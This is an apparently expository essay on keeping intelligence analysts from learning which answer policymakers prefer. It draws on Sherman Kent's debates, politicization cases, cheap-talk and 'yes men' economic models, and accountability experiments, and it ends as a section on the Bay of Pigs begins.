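# Shielding intelligence analysts from policymakers' preferences

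## Analysts, policymakers and the case for keeping them apart

Intelligence analysts are officials who turn collected information into judgments. Policymakers, from desk officers in foreign ministries to presidents, receive those judgments and decide what to do. Policymakers often prefer a particular conclusion, and since the 1940s American intelligence officers have argued about how to keep that preference from influencing the analysis.

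The main way to keep analysts apart from policymakers is institutional separation, which places analysts in an organisation that does not answer to the officials who make the policy in question. Governments can also limit what analysts know. Need-to-know compartmentalization gives people only the secrets their task requires. Its purpose is security, but it can also leave analysts unaware of a decision pending in their own government. Preference shielding is narrower and keeps an adviser from learning which answer the decision-maker wants, whether or not the adviser knows the question.

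These arrangements also bear on a claim from the theory of advice, a branch of economics, that an adviser who knows less about a decision can sometimes tell the decision-maker more. Intelligence agencies have tried versions of this idea for decades. Nobody designed their efforts as an experiment, and part of the record is still secret, but enough is public to check the claim against particular cases.

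### From question to estimate

Raw intelligence, such as an intercepted call or a satellite photograph, needs interpretation. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) describes the analyst's job as combining what the United States collects with what it already knows to explain what is happening and what will probably follow. Curlee worked as a CIA analyst and on the White House staff, and for a time briefed the vice president from the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence agencies' most prestigious product. It gives the president and a few senior officials a daily selection of the agencies' most important judgments.

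Estimates take longer to produce. An estimate is a formal written judgment about something uncertain, such as whether a country will build a nuclear weapon. The most authoritative kind in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate, which the National Intelligence Council produces and the agencies agree on jointly. The Council consists of National Intelligence Officers, whom Griffin, in *Estimating the estimators*, ranks as the government's most senior experts on their regions and subjects.

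The process usually begins with a request from a senior civilian or military official, or from leaders in Congress. The National Intelligence Officer for the subject drafts terms of reference, which set out the questions and divide up the writing, and circulates them among the agencies. Analysts from several agencies write a first draft. The Council criticises it, then agency representatives go through it line by line and attach a level of confidence to each main judgment. Senior agency leaders approve the final text. The process commonly takes months and can take more than a year.

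The procedure descends from the Office of National Estimates, which the CIA set up in 1950 after North Korea's invasion of the South took Washington by surprise. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian of French politics, ran the office from 1952 to 1967, and most later argument about analysts and policymakers starts from him. According to *Beacon and Warning* (2018), an essay on his career, the office had a research staff of only 25 to 30 people. They wrote the drafts, and the Army, the Navy, the State Department and other agencies reviewed them, often in meetings where analysts argued over each paragraph. Kent let anyone comment on any section, so an Air Force officer could object to a passage on politics, and he allowed unresolved disagreements into the final text. He also fought vague language. When he asked his colleagues what odds they attached to the phrase "serious possibility", their answers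 ran from 20 to 80 per cent. Such vague wording can let timid authors avoid a clear judgement and let readers see what they hope to find.

The procedure does not hide the customer from analysts. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, which looks back at his office's work on Cuba in 1962, Kent counted eight or more stages in a full estimate. The first purpose he gave for them was to produce a paper "tailored exactly to the requirements of the policy consumer". An analyst at any of those stages could hardly avoid knowing who had asked for the estimate and roughly why.

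Kent compared an estimate to a pyramid, with facts at the base and reasoning above them that narrows to a conclusion at the point. Partway up, an analyst may see that the conclusion will offend a superior or help a policy he dislikes. He may then be tempted to go back to the same facts and weigh them differently until they support a safer conclusion. He does this without an order, and a reader who checks the facts will find them all in place.

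### Politicization

Bending an intelligence judgment, or its use, toward a wanted conclusion is usually called politicization. It can happen by order, by hint or through the analyst's own caution. The problem is older than the word, which, as Warner (2019) notes in *Politicization and Advantage*, Kent used neither in his 1949 book on intelligence nor in the 1965 reissue. Warner adds that the phrase "politicization of intelligence" started to appear in books only in the 1970s. In 1992 Congress required by law that analysis be "independent of political considerations".

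Curlee sorts politicization into four forms. First, a superior may order a change in a conclusion, or install someone who will make it. Her own example is from Baghdad in March 2005, when a general sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph showing a rise in attacks, an hour before he was due to speak to the president. She printed what was left. Second, officials may hint at the answer they want, without giving an order, through the questions they keep asking and the people they admit to meetings. Third, they may leave the analysis unchanged but use it selectively, quoting the reports that suit them while the dissents stay classified. Fourth, they may retaliate against analysts by dismissing them or revoking the security clearance their careers depend on, which teaches colleagues which conclusions are dangerous. Curlee thinks direct orders are the easiest form to recognise and perhaps the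 rarest. Hints are probably the hardest to prove, because an analyst who gives way can believe he was simply persuaded.

In all four forms the pressure comes from above, but analysts can also slant a judgment on their own initiative, and against a policy as easily as for it. In *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, Jack Davis, who served under Kent and later taught CIA analysts, calls an assessment politicized when the analyst sets out to distort facts and judgments "to support, or oppose" a policy, a political entity or an ideology. He also calls it politicized when conspicuously careless methods produce the same distortion, even if the analyst had no motive to distort.

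Warner describes a case in which analysts leaned against a policy. From 1965 to 1970, CIA economists argued with other agencies, and eventually with their own colleagues, over whether North Vietnam was moving arms through the port of Sihanoukville in officially neutral Cambodia. The economists held that its ruler, Prince Sihanouk, would not permit it. There was little hard evidence at first, and they kept to their view as contrary signs built up. They changed it only in mid-1970, when the Cambodian officers who had overthrown Sihanouk gave Washington proof of the shipments. President Nixon suspected deliberate slanting and said that anyone responsible should lose his job. A CIA historian who later interviewed the participants found that some had believed the US military wanted to widen the war into Cambodia and had been determined not to give it an excuse. He concluded that their policy preferences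 had reinforced intellectual biases already present in the estimates.

These analysts had a clear idea of what the Pentagon hoped to hear, and they leaned away from it. Hiding the military's preference might still have helped, since an analyst who cannot tell which answer leads to a wider war cannot hold that answer back. But probably no one could have hidden it. Leakage is the adviser's ability to guess a hidden preference from other signs, such as speeches, the wording of a question or who was promoted, and such signs were plentiful in the middle of the Vietnam War.

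Honest criticism can look like pressure. Davis held that policymakers are entitled to change the question, ask analysts to re-examine their assumptions, and send a paper back for another look. Part of the friction arises because the two professions treat odds differently. An analyst who calls something unlikely usually means that the odds are about three to one against, and she is ready to move on, but a policymaker with an agenda may find a one-in-four chance well worth pursuing. Davis therefore warned analysts against raising false alarms about pressure. But an analyst asked to look at the same evidence a third time also learns which answer would be welcome, even if the request is proper by Davis's standard. On Curlee's account, this is how hints work.

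Keeping the preferred answer from analysts could solve only part of the problem. It would blunt hints. It would also weaken the threat of retaliation, because analysts who fear punishment slant a judgment only when they can tell which judgment would bring it. It would not stop direct orders, which reveal the preference, or selective quotation, which happens after the analysts have finished. Brown (2020), a former intelligence officer, argues in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* that most politicization is of this last kind, in which policymakers decide first and then pick the reports that suit them. Baghdad and Sihanoukville do not fit this pattern, but two cases cannot show how often analysts slant their judgments, and Warner concedes that nobody knows.

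### What an agency can hide from its analysts

An agency can keep three things from its analysts: the answer the policymaker would prefer, the pending decision or operation, and the sources behind the reports. The reasons for hiding them differ, as do the drawbacks, but discussions of secrecy and objectivity tend to treat them as one.

The only reason to hide policymakers' preferred answer from analysts is to protect the analysts' honesty. Analysts lose little useful information this way, because they can estimate the size of an army without hearing which size would please the general. The difficulty is that the preference can still leak to them.

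When an operation is pending, planners usually keep analysts uninformed for security reasons. Kent gave an imaginary example in his 1949 book, and it also appears in the CIA's *The Content of Intelligence*, a digest of the book for trainees that is mostly in his own words. A planner asks the intelligence staff for everything it can find out about Java. He needs only a small part of it, but naming that part would give away the operation. The staff has other urgent work and wants a reason, which he feels he cannot give. He appeals to their superiors, and the staff is ordered to write an encyclopedia. They may judge the one paragraph he needs unimportant and leave it out.

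Kent describes a further reason military staffs had for hiding plans from intelligence officers. An intelligence officer who knows the strength of his own side, and how the commander means to use it, will think ahead to the battle. He will tend to underrate the enemy if he expects victory and overrate him if he expects defeat. A commander who accepted this reasoning might tell his intelligence staff nothing, or tell only its chief and forbid him to pass the information down. Kent replied that the intelligence officer takes offence at the doubt about his self-control and risks working hard on a useless product. Both points may be true, but neither shows that the commander was wrong about the bias.

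Agencies hide sources to protect agents and methods, not to deceive, but analysts lose the means of weighing what they read. Kent recalled a wartime report about American neglect of the people of Oran, in Algeria, which circulated with a code that meant a good source and doubtful content. One reader traced it and found the text of an off-the-record speech by an important French official. The document mattered because it showed a supposed ally attacking the Americans, which the code had concealed. In another of his examples, a report listed a colony's airfields and distinguished those in use from those only planned. Other offices copied the list, dropped the citation and merged the categories, until a map showed long runways at some forty-eight fields that nobody ever completed. Kent did not blame the lost citation alone, but he thought it had made the error more likely and much harder to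 correct.

He accepted that states need secrets, but he compared security to armour, which you can pile on until the man inside is "absolutely safe and absolutely useless".

### Kent and Kendall in 1949

Kent's views on separation came out of a bad experience at the State Department. When the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, closed in 1945, its research branch moved there. According to Davis in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, the department scattered the researchers among its regional policy bureaus, where they worked directly for the assistant secretaries, and Kent resigned in mid-1946. He finished writing *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* in late 1947, and it was published in 1949.

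Much of the last chapter of Sherman Kent's *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* argues that analysts should work closely with policymakers. Kent compared an intelligence staff to a road contractor, who cannot usefully say how hard a road will be to build until he knows which two places it will join, how much traffic it will carry and how heavy the vehicles will be. As contractor and client talk, each starts suggesting ways round the other's difficulties. Kent argued that analysts need similar guidance. Without it they guess at what to watch, deliver work that is late or irrelevant, and eventually stop caring. Intelligence, he wrote, "cannot serve if it does not know the doer's mind". He considered being too far from policy a greater danger than being too close.

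Kent still refused to put analysts under the people they served. Some of his reasons were practical. Operating offices would borrow the best analysts and keep them, or use up the staff's time on small urgent questions, and analysts spread across many bureaus would no longer test their work against a common standard. Good administration could repair part of that damage, but it could not repair slant. Kent argued that any group with something to get done soon settles on a course of action, often before it has the relevant facts. The choice hardens into a "view", a "position" and a "line", and with time and some opposition it becomes policy. Analysts who work for that group will sooner or later come to support it.

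Kent thought analysts could also take sides when left to themselves. He pointed to supposedly impartial specialists who had read much the same material but split into quarreling supporters of Tito and Mihailovich, rival resistance leaders in wartime Yugoslavia. If people could divide like that under the best conditions, he saw no way for them to do better under a boss who had already chosen a side, and he knew of no remedy.

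For a safeguard, Kent drew on the journalist Walter Lippmann, who in 1922 had urged governments to separate the people who investigate from the people who carry out policy, with different heads and, if possible, different funds. Kent called his own version the compromise usually attempted. He thought intelligence should be administratively separate from its consumers, but that everyone should keep trying every known way to make the two sides familiar with each other.

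Kent's analyst knows the problem, the plan behind it and, if the relationship works, a good deal about what the policymaker hopes to find. Separation removes the analyst's reason to oblige, because the policymaker does not control the analyst's pay or promotion. Kent's remedy thus changes the analyst's motives and, if anything, adds to the analyst's knowledge, whereas preference shielding withholds knowledge and leaves the motives unchanged. His scheme is weakest when the policy is the president's own, because the CIA does not answer to the State Department or the Pentagon but does answer to the president.

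Willmoore Kendall, a political philosopher who had spent about a year as a branch chief in the CIA's early research office, reviewed the book in *The Function of Intelligence* (1949). He credited Kent with making serious public discussion of the subject possible, but attacked most of his assumptions. He complained that Kent and the intelligence chiefs treated the course of events as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" and thought their job was to read it out to the planners. He said they were ashamed of having failed to tell the secretary of state the day and hour of a revolution in Colombia, though he did not think such predictions were an intelligence service's job.

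Kendall distinguished absolute from contingent prediction. An absolute prediction might give the date on which General de Gaulle will come to power in France. A contingent one names the factors that will decide whether and when he does, and shows how outside action could change them. Kendall thought only contingent predictions were useful to someone who has to act. Existing practice made them almost impossible because analysts had to leave the United States out of their research, even when it bore on the question they were studying. Their reports therefore never considered any American policy except the one already in force. Kendall also wanted analysts to write for elected leaders, and thought Kent had them serving middle-ranking planners.

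The argument for contingent prediction is hard to reject. If de Gaulle's prospects depend partly on American policy, a forecast that ignores that policy rests on an unstated guess about it, which the analyst may not know he has made. This is a strong reason not to hide pending decisions from analysts. But policymakers can still hide their preferences, since analysts can work out what would follow from each of four options without knowing which one the secretary of state favours. Kent allowed his analysts to examine alternative courses on request, "without indicating choice". Kendall wanted much more. He thought intelligence should help elected leaders achieve their aims, but analysts who adopt those aims acquire the stake in the outcome that Kent was trying to deny them.

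Davis doubts that Kent and Kendall ever held a real debate. Both taught at Yale, and Kent's preface thanks Kendall among others for reading the manuscript, but Kent seems never to have answered Kendall's review. Most of the argument in Washington at the time was about what kind of central agency to build.

### Kent's later emphasis on distance

Kent's compromise worked best in the 1950s. President Eisenhower ran foreign policy through regular, planned meetings, and estimates went into the briefing books, so policy officials had a reason to tell analysts what they needed. For part of the decade, the CIA's head of analysis and the State Department's head of policy planning, who had been at law school together, shared a car to and from work. President Kennedy's more improvised style often left analysts behind events. The CIA's move to suburban Virginia in the early 1960s put them farther from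 policy officials, and they grew used to working without guidance.

By the 1960s Kent, too, was putting more weight on independence and less on guidance. He warned a colleague that analysts who "go downtown" would turn into policy advocates and "serve power rather than truth". Davis (2003), in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, distinguishes the "Kent of the Book" from the "Kent of the Agency" whom his colleagues remembered. When Robert Gates, then in charge of analysis, pushed CIA analysts closer to policy offices in the 1980s, they quoted the Kent of the Agency to resist him, though Kent's 1949 book would have given Gates a fair amount of support.

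In lectures to trainees in the early 1970s, Kent described both dangers again. He thought warnings failed because analysts and policymakers were too far apart. Policymakers discount warnings because accepting one means starting contingency planning, which may occupy a hundred officials even for a minor crisis, and because they know analysts overwarn for fear of failing to warn at all. But the two groups had sometimes been too close when judging an adversary's intentions. By this Kent meant that they held the same opinion and had little reason to reopen it, not that anyone had applied pressure.

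Brown's best example is Cuba. In September 1962 Sherman Kent's office judged that the Soviet Union would probably not station offensive missiles there, and photographs in October proved it wrong. Brown argues that the error came partly from the analysts' distance from policymaking, which kept them from seeing how American moves, such as stationing Jupiter missiles in Turkey, looked to Soviet leaders.

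Kent had some evidence to the contrary. After the crisis he asked four diplomats, the president's leading advisers on the Soviet Union, what they had thought in September, and all four said they had believed the estimate. Their closeness to American policy had not led them to a different answer. Kent had an interest in spreading the blame, and recollections gathered after the event are weak evidence. Still, the one senior doubter he could name was John McCone, the director of central intelligence, who had little to support his intuition. By Kent's account, the analysts and the people they advised drew the same wrong conclusion from the same record of Soviet caution.

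## Why an adviser who does not know the preferred answer may say more

The CIA economists who misjudged Sihanoukville leaned away from the answer they thought the Pentagon wanted, whereas the hints that Curlee describes push analysts towards the wanted answer. Economists have modelled both distortions, and in both models the adviser has to know or guess what the decision-maker has in mind to distort her advice. Hiding it can therefore make her advice more informative, leaving the decision-maker less uncertain about the facts.

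### An adviser who compensates

The standard model of biased advice comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser knows a fact and sends a message about it to a listener, who then takes an action that matters to both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it carries no direct penalty and the listener cannot check it, so he believes it only as far as the adviser's motives allow. Crawford and Sobel showed that when the two want different actions, the adviser in effect tells the listener only which of several ranges the fact lies in.

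Suppose the strength of an enemy force lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The analyst knows the true strength, s. The policymaker forms a belief about s from her report and acts on that belief plus a lean, t. With a lean of 0.1, a policymaker who believes the strength is 0.5 prepares for 0.6. The analyst wants the preparations to match s, while the policymaker wants them to match s + t. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual preparations and the preferred ones.

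If the policymaker took exact figures at face value, the analyst would understate them. For a force of 0.5 she would report 0.4, so that the 0.1 he adds would bring the preparations to 0.5. If he expected this, he would read 0.4 as 0.5 and still add 0.1, so she would report 0.3, and so on until her figures meant nothing.

A rougher report can stay honest, because changing it would move the policymaker too far. Suppose the analyst can say only "weak" or "strong", with the cut between them at x. On hearing "weak", the policymaker estimates the strength at the middle of the lower range and acts on x/2 + 0.1. On hearing "strong", he acts on (1 + x)/2 + 0.1. The analyst will use the words honestly only if a force exactly at the cut leaves her indifferent between them, so x has to lie halfway between the two actions. This means x = x/2 + 0.25 + 0.1, or x = 0.7. The policymaker then prepares for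 0.45 when he hears "weak" and 0.95 when he hears "strong". An analyst who sees a strength of 0.6 finds 0.45 a little low, but 0.95 would be much worse, so she says "weak".

She cannot credibly use three words. By the same calculation, each range must be shorter than the one below it by four times the lean, which is 0.4 here. If three such ranges added up to 1, the top one would have a negative length.

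With no advice, the policymaker's remaining variance, meaning the average squared error of his belief, is 1/12, or 0.083. A range of width w leaves a variance of w²/12, and the truth falls in that range with probability w, so the two words leave an average variance of (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. This is the policymaker's loss, and the analyst's is higher by 0.01, the square of the lean. With squared losses, the two sides therefore rank patterns of communication in the same order (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2024). The analyst would be better off if she could commit to honest figures, since her loss would fall from 0.041 to 0.01. She cannot, because once he believes her figures, she gains by shading the next one.

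An estimate can be vague even when its author is neither timid nor uncertain, as in this example. The analyst ends up with two words because the policymaker could not believe anything more precise.

Now suppose she does not know which way he leans, and thinks +0.1 and −0.1 equally likely. If she reports r and he believes her, he will prepare for either r + 0.1 or r − 0.1. Her expected loss is half of (r + 0.1 − s)² plus half of (r − 0.1 − s)², which simplifies to (r − s)² + 0.01. Her report cannot change the 0.01, so her loss is smallest when r = s. Reporting a slightly lower figure would reduce her loss if he leans +0.1, but increase it by slightly more if he leans −0.1. She therefore reports the exact truth, he is right to believe it, and his remaining variance is zero.

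The size of the two leans doesn't matter as long as they balance. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, analysed an adviser with two listeners who lean by 0.5 in opposite directions. She can convey nothing to either in private, because with these payoffs no message is credible once the lean reaches 0.25. She can tell both the exact truth in a public announcement, because any lie that suited one listener would backfire with the other. Goltsman and Pavlov note that the same analysis covers a single listener who, as far as the adviser knows, is equally likely to lean either way.

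Honest reporting in this example is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own behaviour while the other keeps to its part. Valsecchi (2018) notes in *Learning from Experts*, a survey of this literature, that an equilibrium with no communication always exists too. The decision-maker expects noise and ignores the adviser, who then has no reason to say anything useful. Shielding makes honest advice possible, but the policymaker still has to expect it and act on it.

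Only the average lean that the analyst expects affects her report. If that average is m, she would like to report s − m, just as if she knew the lean was m, because uncertainty around m only adds a constant to her loss. Leakage therefore weakens shielding gradually, by changing the average she expects.

| What the analyst believes about the lean | Average lean | Finest credible report | Policymaker's remaining variance |
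|---|---|---|---|
| It is +0.1 | 0.1 | Two ranges | 0.031 |
| +0.1 is three times as likely as −0.1 | 0.05 | Three ranges | 0.016 |
| +0.1 and −0.1 are equally likely | 0 | Exact figure | 0 |

Keeping the policymaker's lean out of official papers achieves nothing if all his speeches point to a lean of +0.1. A policymaker with no lean loses just as much information if his analysts are convinced that he has one.

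Hiding a preference can also make advice worse. Suppose that half of all policymakers have no lean and half lean by 0.5. An analyst who knows that her reader is neutral tells him everything. If she cannot tell which kind she is writing for, she faces an average lean of 0.25 and can convey nothing to either. A neutral policymaker therefore does better to show his neutrality, if he can do so in a way that a partisan could not copy. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result for a related model, in which the sender designs her signals in advance and the receiver's beliefs are themselves biased. A sender who does not know the size of the bias cannot precisely target the points where the receiver would change his decision, which sometimes leaves him better off and sometimes leads him to worse choices.

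Shielding also leaves the analyst's own preferences in place. If she wants the preparations to fall short of the true strength by 0.1, perhaps because she fears a wider war, she will shade her figures down even when she cannot guess which way the policymaker leans. Her shading depends on the average gap between the action she wants and the action she expects the policymaker to take, and hiding the policymaker's preferences does not remove the part of that gap that comes from her own.

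Valsecchi describes a more extreme kind of ignorance, from a 1996 model by Watson, in which the expert makes an observation but only the decision-maker knows the code that gives it meaning. Even complete honesty can then be an equilibrium. A technician who measures crates in a photograph without knowing which length would indicate a missile is in roughly this position. She cannot slant the measurement towards a conclusion, but she also cannot notice that a crate of an unexpected shape might matter. Need-to-know rules routinely create this kind of ignorance.

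### An adviser who wants to please

An analyst may care more about her superior's opinion of her than about the policy. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows how an employer can create this motive without meaning to. A worker has to make an effort to find something out. Her boss cannot observe the effort and may never learn the true answer, but he has a rough estimate of his own, so he can judge her work only by how close it comes to his estimate. Rewarding closeness gives her a reason to work, since careful research will tend to produce an answer close to any other honest estimate, but it also gives her a reason to find out what he thinks.

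The damage is easy to calculate in a simple model. Nobody has prior information about the true value X. The boss's estimate B equals X plus an error with variance 1, and the analyst's own finding A equals X plus an independent error with variance 1. The analyst's reward depends only on how close her report comes to B. Precision is one divided by variance, and the precisions of independent estimates add.

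If the boss hides B, the analyst's only evidence about it is her own finding, A, so her best guess is A and she reports that. The boss then has two independent estimates, each with precision 1, so their combined precision is 2 and his remaining variance is 0.5.

If she knows B, she reports B and collects the full reward. The boss learns nothing, so his remaining variance stays at 1. He may also become overconfident. If he takes her report for an independent finding, he will think that two estimates agree and that his variance has fallen to 0.5.

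Most real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose she has a rough idea, C, of his estimate, B, and C equals B plus noise with variance 2. Her own finding, A, differs from B by two independent errors of variance 1, so it is an equally good guide to B, and her best report is the average, (A + C)/2. The boss knows B, so he can double the report and subtract B to get A plus the noise in C, which is an estimate of X with variance 1 + 2 = 3. Adding its precision of 1/3 to his own precision of 1 gives 4/3, so his remaining variance is 0.75. A rumour about the boss's view that is no more reliable than her own research as a guide to that view therefore removes half the benefit of hiding it.

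The formula for noise of variance v is (v + 4)/(2v + 4). Even a poor hint, with noise of variance 8, gives 0.6 and reduces the boss's benefit by a fifth. This calculation assumes that the boss knows how good her hint was and can undo its effect. If he does not know, he loses more.

In this model, the boss's estimate is his view of the facts, whereas the lean in the compensating case is a wish about what to do. Policymakers who want a conclusion often believe it too, and an analyst trying to please them doesn't need to separate the belief from the wish.

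Prendergast showed that a firm may do best to give up performance pay altogether, because a worker on a flat wage has no reason to match anyone else's opinion, but she also has less reason to work. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Their objection is sound, but it probably has less force inside a government agency, where the reward is promotion or access and nobody writes down a formula for either.

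The yes-men problem also depends on the truth staying hidden. If the boss will soon learn the truth, he can reward accuracy directly. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued on these lines that yes-men are mainly a government problem, because a firm that indulges them loses money, while an agency gets no comparable feedback. Block was writing as a partisan of free markets, and firms plainly have yes-men too, but his point about feedback does apply to some intelligence work. Events settle some estimates within months, while others concern an adversary's intentions and may never be clearly tested.

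Robin Hanson, in *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, observed that bosses with yes-men usually make their views known, although the model implies that they should keep their opinions to themselves until the last moment. He suggested that these bosses also answer to someone. A superior who sees that a manager's whole staff disagrees with him may conclude that the manager is incompetent, so the manager wants his staff to be seen agreeing with him. A policymaker who has to defend a decision before Congress or the public has a similar reason to want an estimate that supports it, and he may have little interest in shielding his analysts from his preference.

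Hanson also noted that a boss who judges employees partly by whether they agree with each other should keep them from conferring. American agencies review their estimates jointly, which lets them correct one another's mistakes but also lets one agency's guess about what the White House wants reach all the others.

Knowing the boss's view can also lead a subordinate to contradict it. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, describe a case where only the subordinate knows how accurate her information is. She may then defy an instruction to look competent, since people will suppose that someone who contradicts her superior has good evidence. Such defiance distorts the report as much as conformity does, and it too is possible only if she knows what her superior wants.

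### What ignorance costs

Both models give a reason to hide the answer a policymaker wants, but not to hide what he is deciding. Suppose an analyst has time to study only one of two facts about a new missile, its range or the date when it will be ready. Each has a variance of 0.083, and studying a fact removes all uncertainty about it. The policymaker's decision depends on only one of them. If the analyst knows which one, she studies it and leaves him with no uncertainty. If she does not know, she picks the wrong fact half the time, so the average remaining variance is half of 0.083, or 0.042. With ten possible facts, she picks the right one only one time in ten, and the average rises to 0.075, hardly better than the 0.083 he would have without an analyst.

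The compensating analyst, who knew both the question and the lean, left a variance of 0.031. An agency that hid both would do worse, at 0.042, even though its analysts would be perfectly honest. Once the lean exceeds about 0.14, however, the compensating analyst's report becomes so coarse that hiding both leaves less variance. But an analyst who knows the question and cannot guess the lean leaves no variance, whatever the size of the lean. The case for hiding the preferred answer therefore does not extend to hiding the question. Kent did not separate the two in his remark about knowing "the doer's mind".

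Choosing what to study is harder when the analyst has interests of her own. Deimen and Szalay (2017) modelled an expert who chooses how much to learn about which action is best for him and which is best for the decision-maker. If the expert makes the decision himself, he studies only what is best for him. If he has to persuade a separate decision-maker, who discounts advice based on such one-sided research, in some problems the expert gathers information equally useful to both. He can do so only if he knows what the decision-maker's problem is.

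Policymakers often know things that would help the analyst, so hiding them has drawbacks too. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) models a manager who wants to estimate a project's value and may already have some evidence. She asks a worker, who benefits if the project goes ahead, to collect more. The project goes ahead only if her final estimate comes close enough to the true value. Sharing her evidence lets him direct his search and saves him from rediscovering what she already knows. But it also makes his own effort matter less to the result, so he may work less hard. In the model, she should share her evidence when it saves him a lot of work and may do better to conceal it when it saves him little.

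The manager also has trouble being believed. The worker knows that managers sometimes conceal evidence, so he works less hard even when she truthfully tells him that she has none. If she could commit in advance to a policy on sharing, she would share more often. Unlike the yes-man, this worker gains from an accurate estimate, so the manager hides evidence to keep him working hard, not to keep him honest. An agency that kept policymakers' evidence from analysts for both reasons would also lose the guidance.

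Keeping the preferred answer from an analyst is difficult in practice because the question itself can reveal it. A policymaker who asks only for signs that a port is carrying arms reveals something about what he hopes the analyst will find. Asking for evidence on both sides, or about several options at once, reveals less. By the figures above, a wording that moved her from even odds to three to one would leave a variance of 0.016, well below the 0.042 that comes from not knowing what to study.

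### People who know their audience and people who do not

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested how people think when they expect to justify their opinions to someone whose views they do or do not know. Tetlock had proposed that most people save mental effort where they can, so they move towards their audience's view if they know it, but have to anticipate objections from every side if they do not.

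The researchers randomly assigned 325 participants to groups and asked for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised one set of participants anonymity and said that another institution would analyse their answers. The others expected to explain their opinions to a fellow participant in a taped conversation. Some learned nothing about this person, some learned that the person's views were consistently liberal, and some that they were consistently conservative. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their positions on a scale, and half did so afterwards.

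Two coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity. A score of 1 meant that the writer saw only one side of an issue, 3 that the writer recognised competing considerations, and 5 that the writer also explained how those considerations related to each other. The score did not depend on which side the writer took.

Among people who wrote before taking a position, those who faced an audience of unknown views scored 2.05, compared with 1.56 for those with no audience, 1.66 for those who expected a liberal, and 1.76 for those who expected a conservative. The differences between the unknown audience and each of the others were statistically significant but modest, since even 2.05 is below the level at which a writer clearly weighs two considerations.

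People shifted their stated positions towards an audience whose views they knew. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, people with no audience averaged 4.80, those who expected a liberal averaged 5.49, and those who expected a conservative averaged 4.37. People who did not know their audience's views averaged 4.68, close to those with no audience, so they do not seem to have responded to the uncertainty by moving to the middle of the scale. The participants were liberal as a group, and Tetlock and colleagues thought this had probably limited the shift towards the conservative.

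The order of writing and deciding mattered a great deal. Participants who had already marked their positions wrote simpler thoughts if they had an audience, whatever its views, and used the writing to defend what they had said. Those with no audience scored 1.64 for complexity, against 1.39 for an unknown audience, 1.32 for a liberal one and 1.47 for a conservative one. People facing an unknown audience scored 2.05 if they wrote before taking a position and 1.39 if they wrote afterwards. An agency that hides a policymaker's preference while asking analysts to review an estimate they have already signed may therefore get a more stubborn defence of the old judgment.

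Participants who marked their positions first did not shift significantly towards their audience's view, even though they too knew who the audience would be. Tetlock and colleagues had not expected this. People conformed only after they had spent time thinking, and the researchers concluded that these participants had tried to see the issue as their future partner would and had partly adopted that view. If so, an analyst who bends towards a known preference may do so sincerely, in the course of careful work. This fits Curlee's account of hints.

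The experiment measured the complexity of people's thoughts, not their accuracy, and none of the four issues had a correct answer that the researchers could check. The participants were not experts, and their audience was a stranger with no power over their careers. The result supports the idea that people think more widely when they do not know their audience's preference, but it does not show whether they reach better judgments.

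Other experiments give mixed answers on whether having to justify a judgment makes it more accurate. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 undergraduates to make predictions about strangers, such as a student's grades. Some received only a useful fact, for example that the student worked 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also received irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis. Irrelevant details make most people's predictions more cautious, and they had a larger effect on participants who expected to justify their answers. These participants also made more use of additional informative facts, so they used more of all the information without getting better at telling which of it mattered. Tetlock and Boettger also describe an earlier study in which accountability did make predictions more accurate, because it led to more complex thinking. More thought helps when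 the information is relevant, but intelligence files contain a great deal that is irrelevant.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, criticised the older experiments for relying on single sessions and on stable tasks in which chance played little part. They studied more than a thousand forecasters over ten months in a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies' research arm. Forecasters answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Some were accountable for their reasoning, some for their results, some for both and some for neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the rest. Those accountable for results were more accurate than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but accountability for reasoning made people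 better at sharing what they knew.

The tournament run by Chang and colleagues bears more directly on the yes-men problem than on the 1989 comparison, because it did not vary whether forecasters knew what answer someone wanted. When events will settle a question within months, an agency can reward analysts for being right, and an analyst who knows the boss's opinion gains nothing by copying it unless she thinks it is correct. Hiding the preference matters most for questions that no event will settle soon. A fair test of those needs an experimenter who already has the answer and can show or hide the audience's view, as researchers have since done with language models.

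## Analysts not told of their own government's operations: the Bay of Pigs and the 1983 war scare

On 17 April 1961 about 1,500 Cuban exiles, whom the CIA had recruited, trained and armed, landed at the Bay of Pigs on Cuba's southern coast to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The CIA officers who planned the landing had kept it secret from most of the agency's Cuba analysts, who therefore worked without knowing that a decision was pending. The officers did this for security, not to protect the analysts' objectivity.

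### Who knew about the landing

Richard Bissell's Directorate for Plans ran the CIA's secret operations, and Robert Amory's Directorate of Intelligence did its analysis. Both men answered to the director, Allen Dulles. In *Robert Amory, Jr. Oral History Interview*, Amory (1966) attributed his exclusion from the Bay of Pigs planning partly to custom, since Plans alone handled operations and earlier ones had been small. He also thought that Bissell, a friend of his, was secretive by nature and wanted full control himself.

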